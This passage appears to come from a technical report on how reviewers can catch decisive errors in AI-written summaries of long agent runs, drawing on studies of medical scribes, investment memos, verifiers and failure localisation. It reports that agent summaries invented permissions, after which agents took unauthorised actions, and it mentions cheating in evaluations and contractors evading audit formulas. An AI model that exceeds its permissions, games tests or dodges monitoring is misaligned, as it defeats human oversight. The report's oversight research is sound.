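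That example is a demonstration, and the user study only partly supports it. Participants identified the documents' topics far more accurately with the maps, and the topic map helped somewhat when they judged whether the summary favoured one topic. None of the ten tasks asked them to find something the summary had left out. A topic map is also better suited to finding a missing subject than a missing fact. If an agent changes its scoring rule partway through a long stretch of scoring, that step will sit among similar steps that the summary does cite, so its omission would be hard to see on the map.

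The display also needs a filter, because most uncited steps are harmless and 325 are too many to read. Suppose ten steps in a run changed something outside the agent's workspace, and the summary's claims cite six of them. The reviewer could read the other four in every run, which would come to 800 steps a week. Software can usually find such steps from the recorded tool calls, without relying on another model to judge what matters.

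A cited step can still contain something that the summary omits. A claim about the final score might cite the step that computed it, and the display would mark that step as covered even if it also changed the scoring rule. A summariser can also leave fewer steps uncited by making a vague claim, such as that the agent "carried out routine preparation", and citing steps 1 to 200. The software could reduce this problem by treating very long citations as uncited until the reviewer has opened them.

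## Whether decisive errors lie in what a summary says or in what it leaves out

Checking a summary's claims finds distortions but usually misses omissions, so its value depends on which of the two causes more wrong verdicts. In the 200-run example, checking 13 claims in every run gives a 52% chance of catching a given decisive distortion but almost no chance of catching an omission. Reading 40 random steps gives a 10% chance of catching either, if one step is enough to expose the error. Checking claims therefore catches more decisive errors than reading steps does when more than about 19% of those errors are distortions.

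The best evidence on that percentage comes from medicine, where doctors have counted both kinds of error in the same notes and graded the harm those errors could do.

### Counts from medical notes

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, ran 18 experiments with 25 mock consultations in each, which produced 450 notes. GPT-4 wrote nearly all of them. Fifty doctors took part in the checking, with two assigned to each note. They looked for evidence in the transcript for every sentence of the note, then searched the transcript for clinically relevant sentences that the note had left out. A senior clinician settled disagreements. The doctors marked an error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment, which is close to this report's definition of a decisive error.

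| | Distortions | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Sentences with an error | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 | 286 |
| Major errors per sentence checked | 0.65% | 0.58% |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |
| Notes with at least one major error, if errors are independent | 17% | 47% |

The first three rows are the published counts, and the others are calculated from them. Dividing by 450 gives the errors per note. If notes average m major errors and the errors fall independently, the chance that a note has at least one is 1 − exp(−m). Real errors probably cluster in the worst notes, which would lower both figures in the last row. A rate per claim would be lower than the rate per sentence, because one sentence can contain several claims. With two claims in each note sentence, the 84 major distortions would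 come to about 0.32% of claims.

Asgari and colleagues conclude that distortions are more likely than omissions to cause harm, since 44% of distortions were major, compared with 17% of omissions. This is true of individual errors, but omissions were so much more common that they account for 286 of the 370 major errors, or 77%. A reviewer who perfectly checked every sentence of every note would have caught only the other 23%.

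The 23% is an average over very different prompts. With one early version of the instructions, 25 notes had 61 major omissions and at most four major distortions, so distortions were at most about 6% of the major errors. With a later version, there were two major distortions and no major omissions, so the share was 100%. Another prompt produced one major distortion and ten major omissions, or 9%. The pooled figures also include one experiment with notes written by clinicians and one that started from a deliberately bad note.

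Counting by sentence may also exaggerate the number of omissions. A doctor and patient can spend several sentences on one fact that a note would record in a few words. If each missing fact took up three transcript sentences, the 286 major omissions would be about 95 missing facts, not far above the 84 distortions.

The mix of errors was different in real visits. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, had 31 physicians rate 356 notes that an AI scribe had drafted from their own consultations. Omissions affected 18% of the notes, invented statements 11.5%, and wrong or misattributed details from the conversation 9.3%. The physicians also rated each error's potential for harm from 0 to 5. At levels 4 and 5 there were seven omissions and 14 distortions, of which nine were invented statements and five were wrong details. The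 distortions included an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which the doctor had not proposed, and the omissions included a CT scan that the doctor had discussed.

These counts are small. If serious distortions and omissions were equally common, a split at least as uneven as 14 to seven would still occur about one time in five. The method may also detect distortions more readily than omissions, because the physicians judged the notes a few hours after the visit without going through a transcript. Reading a false sentence can remind a doctor what happened, but a detail missing from the note goes uncounted if the doctor has forgotten it.

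Other medical studies mostly found more omissions, but they tell us less about decisive errors:

- In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, 47% of GPT-4's summaries had omissions and 42% had invented content, according to figures quoted by Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*.
- Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, collected ten physicians' comments on 147 summaries of patient charts. The comments mentioned missing information 46 times and false information five times. One summary left out that the patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant. The physicians were commenting freely, so they may have overlooked plausible false statements, and the tool could handle only 8,192 tokens.
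- In *CARE* (2026), three annotators each labelled about 300 of 2,754 source sentences as important and missing from the summary, and between 36 and 47 of 772 summary sentences as unsupported. Most of the omissions came from one of the three datasets.

A better model can also change the ratio of omissions to unsupported additions. Verma, Bains and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds*, split five simulated cases into clinical details, about 100 per case, and had three physicians look for each detail in the AI-written notes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet omitted 21.6% of the details, and its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, omitted 9.3%. Unsupported additions rose from 1.3% to 3.9%, though with only five cases that rise could be due to chance. Most of the errors could have done little or no harm.

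*Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* reports fewer omissions than wrong entries. A video-enabled AI scribe recorded simulated medication histories, getting 36 of 2,160 data points wrong and omitting ten. Medication histories consist largely of standard fields, such as the drug's name and strength, which probably makes it harder to leave something out.

### How the counting changes the result

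*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) examined 565 notes that three commercial scribes wrote from the same 142 consultations. AI models proposed thousands of possible errors, and a panel of other AI reviewers tried to refute the more important ones. Omissions made up 23.1% of the errors that remained, compared with 54% to 86% in four earlier audits by human reviewers.

The scribes may differ between the two studies, but the studies also used different standards for counting errors. When Fox and colleagues replaced their strict review instruction with a lenient one and changed nothing else, the share of candidate errors accepted rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. A physician's review gave some support to both standards. The physician upheld 20 of 21 errors that the strict panel had accepted, but also judged all nine rejected candidates in the same sample to be genuine failures. Fox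 and colleagues found omissions in 15.4% of notes, close to the 18% that Taylor and colleagues reported, so the two studies differ more in how many other errors they counted than in how often they found omissions.

AI reviewers may also be poorly suited to finding omissions. In a companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) gave AI judges pairs of notes that differed by one error. The judges scored the flawed note lower 79–94% of the time when the error was added or altered content, but 50–63% of the time when it was an omission. Guessing would give 50%. Fox and colleagues think their own count of omissions is probably too low.

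Experts also disagree about omissions. Lin and colleagues showed two clinicians up to ten possible omissions from each of 25 hospital summaries. On average, at least one clinician confirmed 5.6 omissions per summary, but both agreed on only 2.8. Whether an omission is important is partly a matter of opinion, so a count of "major" omissions depends partly on who did the counting.

### Legal texts, public meetings and agent runs

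Outside medicine the evidence is much thinner. Farzi and colleagues give no error rates for their deposition summaries. They cite a finding that AI legal research tools produced invented content over 17% of the time, but those tools were answering legal questions, not summarising testimony.

CJR's *I Tested How Well AI Tools Work for Journalism* (2025) compared AI and human summaries of local government meetings. The long AI summaries (about 500 words) included only around half the facts in the human ones, but fewer than 1% of the facts in summaries by ChatGPT-4o, the best of the four tools, were wrong or invented. For short summaries, three of the four tools did better than the human writers and included more facts. The testers didn't grade the missing facts by importance, so the omissions might not change any reader's conclusions about the meeting.

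*When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) examines the summaries that agents write for themselves when they run out of room for their full history. The tasks were synthetic, with a ledger of what the agent was allowed to do, and the main tests used two small open models. Between 1.2% and 2.4% of summaries stated a restriction that didn't exist, and between 0.1% and 1.3% claimed a permission that the agent didn't have. These are minimum rates because the AI readers that confirmed the errors saw only summaries that a simple program had flagged.

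False statements in a summary about what an agent is permitted to do can be decisive. In two sets of reruns, agents that continued from summaries containing them took unauthorised actions in 24 of 120 runs. When Chu replaced the false sentences with neutral filler, the number fell to seven. Chu planned this pooled comparison only after seeing the data, and a later set showed a smaller drop, from 17 to 11 of 48 runs.

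Chu counted only distortions, but omissions can do similar damage. Chu cites work in which agents took prohibited actions after a summary dropped a safety constraint. Nobody seems to have counted both kinds of error in summaries of agent runs or depositions and separated the decisive ones from the minor ones. A reviewer in either field who wants to know how decisive errors divide between distortions and omissions has to use figures from medicine or measure it.

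### Errors that one passage can't settle

A reader can catch many errors by checking a single passage of the source. In the charts that Kahl and colleagues studied, for example, a summary called a patient's valve disease moderate when the cardiologist's note described it as severe, a mistake that any reader who opens the note will see.

Other errors can be caught only by checking at least two passages in the source. In one of Chu's runs, Ben Mehta approved a renaming at step 1 and withdrew his approval at step 3. The summary recorded the approval with a condition attached and left out the withdrawal. A reviewer who opened only step 1 would find a real approval and might well pass the claim. Of 42 summaries with a confirmed false permission, 18 followed an approval that someone had later withdrawn. Most of the rest followed a remark by someone with no authority to approve anything, such as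 "cron tweaks don't need approval". A reviewer has to know who the approver is to see that this remark doesn't count, and the approver's identity may be recorded elsewhere.

Fox and colleagues found that two of the three scribes recorded a treatment as given although the clinician had explicitly retracted it. They found this in only one of 142 consultations, so such errors may be far less common in medical conversations than false permissions based on withdrawn approvals were in Chu's tests.

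One source passage may show that a fact matters, but the reviewer has to check the whole summary before concluding that the fact was omitted. Fox and colleagues mapped 1,791 facts in clean medical notes and found that 32% appeared in more than one place. Among the most critical details that a scribe might plausibly get wrong, the share was 52%. When they tried to delete every trace of a fact from a note, 44% of the attempts failed, mostly because some trace remained or the note no longer read naturally. A reviewer who finds no mention of an allergy under "Allergies" should therefore check the plan before calling it an omission.

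Source sentences also need context. A single lab result means little alone, so Lin and colleagues gave their clinicians the complete hospital notes and a short AI-written explanation of where each sentence fitted into the patient's history.

These results don't give a general figure for how many decisive errors need evidence from distant parts of a source. Chu's 18 of 42 applies to one narrow kind of claim in synthetic tasks. If it held more widely, it would reduce the effectiveness of scattered reading most, because a random handful of steps rarely includes both of the ones needed. A reviewer checking a claim about an approval can do much better by searching the rest of the log for the same approver or action.

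### The elusion test

Lawyers use an *elusion test* to measure what a selection has left out. In a large lawsuit, each side may have to search millions of documents and hand over the relevant ones. People or software sort the documents, and most end up in a discard pile that nobody intends to read again. For the test, the lawyers read a random sample from that pile. The *elusion rate* is the share of the sample that should have been kept.

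To find omissions, the reviewer also draws a random sample of the steps that no claim in the summary cites, which number 65,000 a week in the example. The reviewer asks whether each sampled step is relevant to the verdict. If it is, the reviewer searches the summary for the same information, because a summary can mention a fact without citing that step. If the information isn't there, the step counts as an omission.

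Suppose one in 400 uncited steps should have been in a summary. A random sample of about 1,200 of the week's uncited steps then has a 95% chance of including at least one of them, and reviewing the sample takes only 15% of the reviewer's budget. If the reviewer finds three such steps, the elusion rate is 0.25%, which implies that the summaries left out about 160 important steps that week. Because this estimate is based on only three steps, the true number could be anywhere from about 30 to 470.

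An elusion rate as low as 0.25% can be misleading, and lawyers can misread such rates too. If the 200 summaries mention 480 important steps and omit another 160, they miss a quarter of the important steps. The summaries leave out so many steps in total that a tiny fraction of the omissions can be a large share of the important ones.

The test is far weaker for a single run. If only one of a run's 400 steps matters and the summary omits it, the reviewer has to read 309 of the 325 uncited steps for a 95% chance of finding it. Without knowing which steps were uncited, the reviewer would have to read 380, so the citations save 71 steps. The test isn't much better across the week if only two of the 65,000 uncited steps are decisive omissions. Finding at least one with 95% confidence takes about 50,500 steps, more than six weeks of reading. Even if the reviewer used the whole budget of 8,000 steps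 on uncited steps and found no decisive omissions, there could still be 22 among the 65,000.

An elusion test is therefore best used to measure how much a summariser tends to leave out, and repeated whenever the model or its instructions change. To find particular omissions, a reviewer needs a way to search the unused source text. Lin and colleagues trained a model on summaries written by clinicians to predict which sentences of a hospital record a clinician would include. Their software takes the 100 highest-ranked sentences, from an average of about 580 per admission, and has a language model discard those that the AI summary already covers. Clinicians confirmed an average of 5.6 omissions per summary among the top ten candidates, but this count excludes any omissions further down the list. The trained model would also give a low rank to facts that clinicians habitually leave out of their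 own summaries.

### Which check the error mix favours

The next table applies the medical mixes to the 200-run example, with two bad runs a week. It shows the chance of catching at least one bad run if the reviewer spends the whole budget on one kind of check. It assumes that every omission is in an uncited step, that each error found by reading steps is visible in just one step, and that the reviewer recognises every error they come across.

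| Decisive errors that are distortions | 13 claims in every run | 40 random steps in every run | 40 random uncited steps in every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% (one of Asgari's better prompts) | 9% | 19% | 21% |
| 23% (all of Asgari's notes) | 22% | 19% | 18% |
| 67% (Taylor's notes) | 57% | 19% | 8% |
| 100% | 77% | 19% | 0% |

Reading only uncited steps barely beats reading steps at random, even when nearly all the errors are omissions, because most of the run is uncited. Checking claims has a much larger advantage over random reading when more of the errors are in the claims. At Asgari and colleagues' average of 23%, claim checks do slightly better than random reading, and they do much better if sentence counts exaggerate the omissions. That is a reason to start with claims when the mix of errors is unknown, though a reviewer whose summariser resembles the one in the first row would catch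 half as many bad runs as by reading at random.

A team could estimate what share of its decisive errors are distortions by reading whole runs at random and classifying each decisive error it finds. Reading 20 runs a week, it would have about ten errors to classify after 50 weeks. If four of them were distortions, the 95% interval for the true share would run from 12% to 74%, which includes the 19% at which random steps and claim checks do equally well.

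## Whether warning signals find rare errors better than chance

A risk signal is worth following if the runs it ranks highest contain more of the decisive errors than a random sample of the same size would. Twenty runs picked at random from the week's 200 contain, on average, 10% of the runs with decisive errors, so the signal's top 20 should contain more than 10% of them.

Researchers more often check the flags themselves and report *precision*, the share of flags that are correct. A signal can have high precision and still miss most errors.

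### What correct flags leave unknown

Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, had four AI agents write 1,440 memos about 30 companies over 12 quarters, using only the companies' official filings and related documents. Software then split the memos into 77,272 claims and compared each one with the same documents. It marked a claim as refuted only if the documents directly contradicted it. In total, 1,063 claims were refuted, and the rate ranged from 1.17% to 1.77% across the four agents.

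People reviewed 200 of the refuted claims and agreed with the software on 188, so the precision of these flags was 94%. That result says nothing about the 76,209 claims the software didn't mark as refuted. If the 94% holds for all the refuted claims, the software found about 1,000 real errors. Its capture rate then depends on how many errors are left in the rest:

| Assumed error rate among the other 76,209 claims | Errors missed | Capture rate |
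|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 76 | 93% |
| 1% | 762 | 57% |
| 5% | 3,810 | 21% |

The 188 confirmations fit all three rows equally well. Luo and colleagues identify one kind of error that the software probably misses. When a memo describes something that happened after the reporting period, nothing in the documents contradicts it, so the software is likely to label the claim "unverified". It gave that label to 5,741 claims, and a reviewer looking for missed errors could start by sampling those.

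The refuted claims were also spread over too many memos to guide a reviewer with little time. About 40% of the memos contained at least one, so a reviewer who could read a tenth of the memos would get through only a quarter of the flagged ones. Even if every decisive error were in a flagged memo, the capture rate would be about 0.25 unless the reviewer could tell serious contradictions from trivial ones, and the software doesn't grade them by seriousness.

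The errors made by Codex, the agent that ran on GPT-5.5, were clustered, which could help reviewers find them. Its 402 refuted claims fell in only 133 of its 360 memos, about three in each. If its errors had been independent of one another, about 68% of its memos would have contained at least one, rather than 37%. A reviewer who finds an error in a Codex memo therefore has good reason to check the rest of that memo before opening another. The other three agents' errors were less concentrated, at about 1.5 per affected memo.

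In a third of its refuted claims, Codex said that a company hadn't disclosed a figure when it had. Its memo on Home Depot, for example, lists comparable sales growth as "not disclosed", although the earnings release gives it as 0.8%. Because Codex made a false claim instead of just leaving the figure out, a check of the memo's claims can catch the error.

### A verifier whose misses were counted

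Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, checked both the claims their verifier flagged and a sample of those it accepted. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions about heart disease from memory. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, compared each claim with passages from the European guidelines and marked it as supported, refuted or impossible to verify. The team used four ways of retrieving the passages and ran each three times.

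The verifier's precision was much lower than in the memo study. In a manual audit of all 606 flags, only 284 pointed to real errors, which a practising doctor confirmed. Most of the others were mistakes by the verifier, and some concerned claims that were correct according to another source or an earlier guideline.

To look for errors the verifier had missed, the doctor judged 100 accepted claims without seeing the models' verdicts and found five wrong. After weighting the sample, Masimov and colleagues estimate that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong, or about 452 out of 14,274, with a 95% range from 95 to 963.

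The verifier flagged 284 errors and missed an estimated 452, so it caught roughly 39% of errors while flagging only 4% of claims, which is between nine and ten times better than chance. Given the range for missed errors, the share caught could be anywhere from 23% to 75%, but even 23% is far above the 4% expected by chance. The comparison isn't perfect, because the audit of flags assessed whether a claim contradicted the guideline, while the doctor's blind review assessed whether it was clinically correct.

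The verifier with poor precision was still useful for finding errors. A reviewer would find an error in nearly half of the claims it flagged, compared with about one in 30 of the claims it accepted.

Running the verifier again found more errors. A single run caught 36% to 41% of the 59 distinct errors the audit had confirmed, and three runs together caught 71% to 80%. Only about 12% of the errors that a retrieval method caught came up in all three of its runs. These percentages are probably too high, because all 59 errors come from questions where the verifier flagged something at least once.

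Claims flagged under all four retrieval methods were real errors 56% of the time, compared with 26% for claims flagged under just one. But keeping only the claims flagged under at least three methods would have missed 21 of the 59 confirmed errors. If errors are rare and serious, it makes more sense to keep every flag and start with the claims flagged under the most methods.

The team also had GPT-5.4 judge 300 of the claims that the verifier had accepted, using the same passages, and it rejected 11. The doctor found that three of those 11 were wrong, compared with two of 89 drawn at random from the claims that both models accepted. After weighting, the 11 rejected claims (3.7% of the 300) contained about a third of the remaining errors, so checking them would find errors at more than eight times the rate of checking claims at random.

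That estimate depends on only five errors, so the true rate could be very different. The second judge was the same model that had written the answers, which might have made it too lenient, although its objections were still informative. All five missed errors were small deviations, such as a threshold of 175 beats per minute where the guideline has 170. Nobody knows whether a second model would be as good at catching an error that changes a verdict.

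### When there are more flags than a reviewer can read

A signal that flags nearly every error can still be of limited use if it also flags too many correct summaries. In *PerHalluEval* (2025), which tests models on Persian texts, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite rejected 99.1% of the summaries that contained invented content but accepted only 65.5% of the correct ones.

If a model with those rates judged the week's 200 runs, it would flag both bad runs and about 68 of the 198 sound ones. The reviewer can read only 20 of the 70. If nothing else distinguishes them,

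capture rate = share of errors flagged × share of flagged runs read

which here is 0.991 × 20/70, or 0.28. A signal that flagged only 60% of bad runs but 5% of sound ones would do much better. It would flag about 11 runs a week, so the reviewer could read them all and have nine left to draw at random from the rest.

When errors are rare, false alarms make up most of the workload, and their rate can change for trivial reasons. *HALLMARK* (2026) tests models that look for invented references in bibliographies. Rewording the instructions alone changed the same model's false alarm rate by 10 to 37 percentage points. In the 200-run example, a rise of 10 points would add about 20 false alarms, enough to fill the reviewer's week. A team that rewrites its instructions should measure the signal again.

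A score is more useful than a yes-or-no flag because the reviewer can read the highest-scoring runs first and stop when time is up. CAISI (2025), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, describes a system that could produce such a ranking, in which three models search transcripts of AI evaluations for cheating. Each model gets a list of known ways to cheat on that test, plus a general category for anything else. It gives every instance it finds a confidence score from 1 to 10, a justification and the relevant message numbers. CAISI reports detections with an average score of at least 5. Measuring how much cheating the system misses would require reading a random sample of the transcripts that scored below 5.

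Omissions are harder for these systems to detect. *Empirical Analysis and Detection of Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Bug Report Summaries* (2026) trains small models to find errors in summaries of software faults. Missed omissions or implicit information contributed to 54.6% of the cases where the detector passed a flawed summary. They also appeared in about half of its high-confidence wrong predictions, so a reviewer who checked only the summaries where the detector was unsure would miss most of these cases.

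The way an AI judge is asked to look for omissions may affect how well it finds them. In *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), GPT-5 did well at finding parts of a conversation that a summary had left out. It started from the source, because it had to decide about each turn of the conversation separately. The AI judges that Fox and colleagues tested scored whole medical notes and detected omissions little better than chance. The two tests used different texts and errors, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it agrees with the auditors' rule that a check for omissions should start from the source.

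### Confidence scores and the cost of measuring accuracy

The simplest warning signal is the model's own confidence. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, tested whether using it can reduce the number of answers people must check to estimate how often a model is right. Finding rare errors is a different problem, and a signal that is good for one can be bad for the other.

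Choi and colleagues used 8,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a text-only multiple-choice test, and 1,000 from MMMU-Pro, which also has images. Ten models took the first test and eight took the second, and each gave the probability that its answer was correct. Because the correct answers were known, the researchers could simulate an audit by revealing a few of them, estimating the model's accuracy from those, and comparing the estimate with its actual accuracy. They repeated this 5,000 times for each sampling plan and sample size.

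On MMMU-Pro, all eight models were overconfident on average. They answered between 27.2% and 63.5% of the questions correctly, and the gap between confidence and accuracy was as large as 59.6 percentage points. But answers with higher confidence were generally more likely to be right, so confidence could still be used to sort answers into groups. As with the risk groups of agent runs, sampling randomly within each group and weighting the results correctly keeps the estimate unbiased even if the signal is badly calibrated.

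GPT-5.5 answered 80.54% of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly. The error in estimating that figure from 200 checks depended heavily on how the checks were divided among the confidence groups. An equal split gave a typical error of 4.56 percentage points. Matching each group's share of the checks to its share of the answers reduced the error to 2.46 points. The best possible division, which requires knowing in advance how much accuracy varies within each group, reduced it only slightly further, to 2.41 points.

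Dividing the checks equally among the groups did badly because most answers had high confidence. Suppose 90% of the answers were in the top group and 85% of those were correct. With five groups, an equal division would give that group 40 of the 200 checks, and it alone would contribute about 5.1 points of uncertainty. A proportional division would give it 180 checks and reduce that to about 2.4 points.

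Sorting by confidence saved the equivalent of about 50 checks. A simple random sample of 200 answers, with no groups, would have a typical error of about 2.8 points, and reaching 2.46 would take roughly 250 answers. The fall from 4.56 to 2.46 overstates how useful confidence was, because dividing the checks equally was worse than ignoring confidence.

These results don't include a capture rate, but the same invented split shows how checking only low-confidence answers might miss many errors. GPT-5.5 got about 1,560 of the 8,000 questions wrong. If the top group contained 7,200 answers and 15% were wrong, it would hold 1,080 of the errors. A reviewer who read all 800 of the less confident answers would find about 480 errors, or 31% of the total. About 60% of the answers read would be wrong, roughly three times the rate expected in a random sample, but more than two-thirds of all errors would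 be in the top group.

The second part of the work tested whether another model could do most of the checking. A judge model marks every answer as right or wrong, and people check a sample to measure the judge's own mistakes. Let s be the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, a the share of wrong answers it accepts, and q the share of all answers it accepts. The model's true accuracy is then

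accuracy = (q − a) / (s − a)

The correction works well only if s and a are far apart. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.5 as a judge accepted 84.4% of correct answers and 40.2% of wrong ones. The difference is 0.442, so a one-point error in the measured acceptance rate becomes an error of about 2.3 points in the estimated accuracy.

Eight models judged one another's answers, which made 56 pairs on each test. Using the judge required fewer human checks than simple random checking in only six pairs on MMLU-Pro and in none on MMMU-Pro. In the best pair, GPT-5.5 judging Llama-3.1-8B, random checking would need 1.45 times as many human checks for the same precision.

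A judge could be right most of the time and still not reduce the number of human checks. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but using it would have taken four times as many human checks as random sampling. GPT-5.5 was correct 80.5% of the time, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been right almost as often as Claude Sonnet 5.

Even the six successful pairs would do less well in practice than calculated, because the calculation assumes unlimited free judgments and a ready supply of answers already known to be right or wrong. A team would have to do more checking to find enough wrong answers. When Choi and colleagues included the cost of running the judge, the six pairs were worth using only if a human check cost more than a threshold that ranged from about $0.09 to $21.55. Reading a run costs $100 in the contractor example, so the obstacle for that team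 would be judges that accept too many wrong answers. The tests also used multiple-choice questions with known answers, which are much easier to mark than a summary of a long run.

The correction fails almost completely when errors are rare. If a judge with GPT-5.5's rates on MMMU-Pro reviewed a week of runs, it would accept 84.0% of them on average if 1% were bad and 83.5% if 2% were bad. Because the difference is only half a percentage point, a small mistake in measuring the judge's own rates could hide a doubling of the error rate.

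The same judge might still be quite good at finding the bad runs. It would reject about 60% of them and about 16% of the sound ones, or 32 runs a week. A reviewer who read 20 of the rejected runs at random would have a capture rate of about 0.37 and a 61% chance of catching at least one of two bad runs, compared with 19% for 20 runs drawn at random from the whole week. Nobody has shown that judges keep these rates on agent runs, but the six pairs out of 56 don't mean that a judge is no use for choosing what to read.

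### Finding the step where a run went wrong

A signal that points to the right step saves more reading than one that points only to the right run. Researchers have tested whether a model can find the right step in failed runs by asking it to name the earliest step that introduced the error responsible for the failure. An error that made a run fail is not the same as a decisive error in the summary, because the summary may report the failure accurately. If the summary does not report the failure, though, that step is probably the one the reviewer needs to see.

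Early methods rarely found the step that caused a failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a collection of failed runs called Who&When, and its best method identified the correct step 14.2% of the time. Newer models do much better on some tests. In *CatchBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 identified the correct step in 45.2% of failed runs, and repeated attempts with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 scored between 45.2% and 50.0%.

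A reviewer can usually open more than one step, so how often a shortlist includes the error matters more. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports this rate for a method that ranks every step. An open model reads the run, and the method gives a step a higher score the less the model's internal representation of it resembles patterns common in other failed runs. The method then passes part of each step's score back to the earlier steps that the model paid most attention to when reading it. The next table gives the results with the model Qwen3.5-9B. The last column is calculated from the paper's figure for a single random guess.

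| Failed runs | Average steps | Top step is correct | Correct step in top three | Correct step in top five | Correct step in five random steps, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, short runs | 9 | 48% | 75% | 91% | 61% |
| TraceElephant, Captain-Agent | 21 | 36% | 64% | 76% | 43% |
| TraceElephant, Magentic-One | 29 | 23% | 33% | 43% | 26% |
| Who&When, long runs | 52 | 34% | 43% | 51% | 25% |

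TraceElephant is another collection of failed runs, produced by the agent systems Captain-Agent and Magentic-One. The 91% in the first row is less impressive than it looks, because those runs have at most ten steps and five steps make up at least half of each run. The last row is closer to a reviewer's situation. Runs there averaged 52 steps, and the five steps chosen included the right one about half the time, roughly twice as often as random steps would. With a different open model, the figure was 60%. Each test on the long runs used only 29 runs, so a single run changes the result by more than three percentage points.

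The method needs no human labels for most of its data, but Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues used a fifth of the labelled runs to choose its settings. When they built the reference patterns from one collection and applied them to another, accuracy fell, though it stayed well above chance in the examples they describe.

Much of the difficulty comes from errors that cause more visible problems later. In one of the long runs, the task was to find what three carriers charge to mail a DVD to Colombia. The browsing agent ignored an instruction to look up DHL, opened a FedEx page instead, and returned an empty form with no price. The coordinating agent recorded FedEx as done, and every later step relied on that record. A method that scores each step separately tends to pick one of the later steps, where the symptoms are clearer.

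*Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) found something similar with GPT-5.1. Many of the predictions its researchers reviewed pointed to a later step in the same chain of errors, such as the step where the agent submitted its answer. A near miss like that may be good enough for a reviewer, because someone who sees that the submitted answer has no basis can work backwards to the original error. This takes extra reading, which a count of correct steps doesn't include.

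Some simple rules also do surprisingly well. *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (2026) records AI systems doing scientific work. In 68.1% of its 116 flawed runs, the first error was in the first step. A rule that always picked that step would be right that often without using a model, compared with about 7% of the time for a random guess. The researchers warn that this partly reflects how they set up the runs, but a team testing a compute-heavy signal should still compare it with rules like "read the first step" as well as with chance.

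All of these tests start with runs known to have failed, which limits their use to a reviewer. In a week with 198 sound runs and two bad ones, the method would still list the top five steps for every run, and the ranking wouldn't show which runs were bad. The reviewer would have to open five steps in each of the 200 runs, or 1,000 steps.

If the method worked as well as it did on the long Who&When runs, its capture rate of 51% would give about a 76% chance of catching at least one bad run, using an eighth of the reviewer's budget. But the runs in the example are almost eight times as long, and the method has to rank far more harmless steps. It also helps only if the reviewer can recognise the error from the shortlisted steps. A fairer test would mix failed runs with successful ones, give the reviewer a summary that hides the failure, and measure how many failures the reviewer finds within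 a fixed amount of reading.

### Smears, tax returns and clinical trials

Laboratories, tax authorities and drug companies have long had to find mistakes in large amounts of mostly sound work. Their methods for choosing what to check are useful models, though they don't show how large a share of errors an AI signal can catch.

Laboratories that screen cervical smears face much the same problem as the reviewer, because the dangerous mistake is an abnormal smear among the many that a screener has passed. US rules require laboratories to re-examine at least 10% of the smears read as negative, including some chosen at random and some from patients known to be at high risk of cervical cancer. Suppose a laboratory has passed 10,000 smears and 20 of them are abnormal. A random sample of 1,000 would include two of the abnormal smears on average. If the 1,000 patients at highest risk accounted for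 40% of the missed cases, re-examining their smears would cover eight.

The directed part of this plan relies on a patient's medical history, which is separate from the slide the screener misread. Signals for AI summaries are often less independent, because a second model reads the same log and may make the same mistake. The closest equivalent for an agent run would be something the summariser didn't produce, such as the type of task or the agent's permission to delete data.

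The US Internal Revenue Service audits a random sample of tax returns to estimate how much tax people fail to report. It also uses the results to update the formulas that score other returns for audit. A team reviewing agent runs could likewise use random checks to improve how it selects other runs for review.

Agent reviewers would learn more slowly than tax auditors, however. Underreported tax is common enough that random audits find plenty of examples, but a reviewer who reads 20 random runs a week would find only about ten bad ones in 50 weeks. Ten examples are enough to show that a signal misses some errors, but far too few to train a new signal. Taxpayers may also learn what the formula flags and avoid it, and a dishonest contractor could do the same.

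Clinical trials offer a way to target checks without predicting where the errors are. Companies that run trials have traditionally compared every entry in the trial database with the patient's medical record, a process called *source data verification*. In a targeted version, they check only the entries that matter most to patients' safety and the trial's result, such as consent, eligibility, the main outcome and serious side effects.

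This method carries over well to checking the five claims on which an approval depends, because the reviewer can choose them by importance, without a risk signal. In both settings, however, it misses omissions. Comparing the recorded side effects with the medical record will confirm the ones in the database, but to find a side effect that nobody entered, the company's monitor has to start from the medical record.

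## Whether a reviewer recognises an error once the source is open

A monitor can open the right medical record and overlook the side effect in it, and a reviewer can open the right step of an agent's run and miss the error. Most of the detection rates calculated so far are based on the assumption that reviewers recognise every error in the material they open.

### Nonsampling risk and the recognition rate

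Auditors treat such oversights as part of nonsampling risk. Under paragraph 11 of the PCAOB's AS 2315, an auditor may fail to recognise a misstatement in a document they examine, and the procedure would then be ineffective even if they examined every item. (An amended version of the paragraph takes effect on 15 December 2026.)

The *recognition rate*, d, is the probability that a reviewer notices an error in material they have opened. If a reviewer draws b of n units at random and one of them contains an error, then

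detection rate = (b/n) × d

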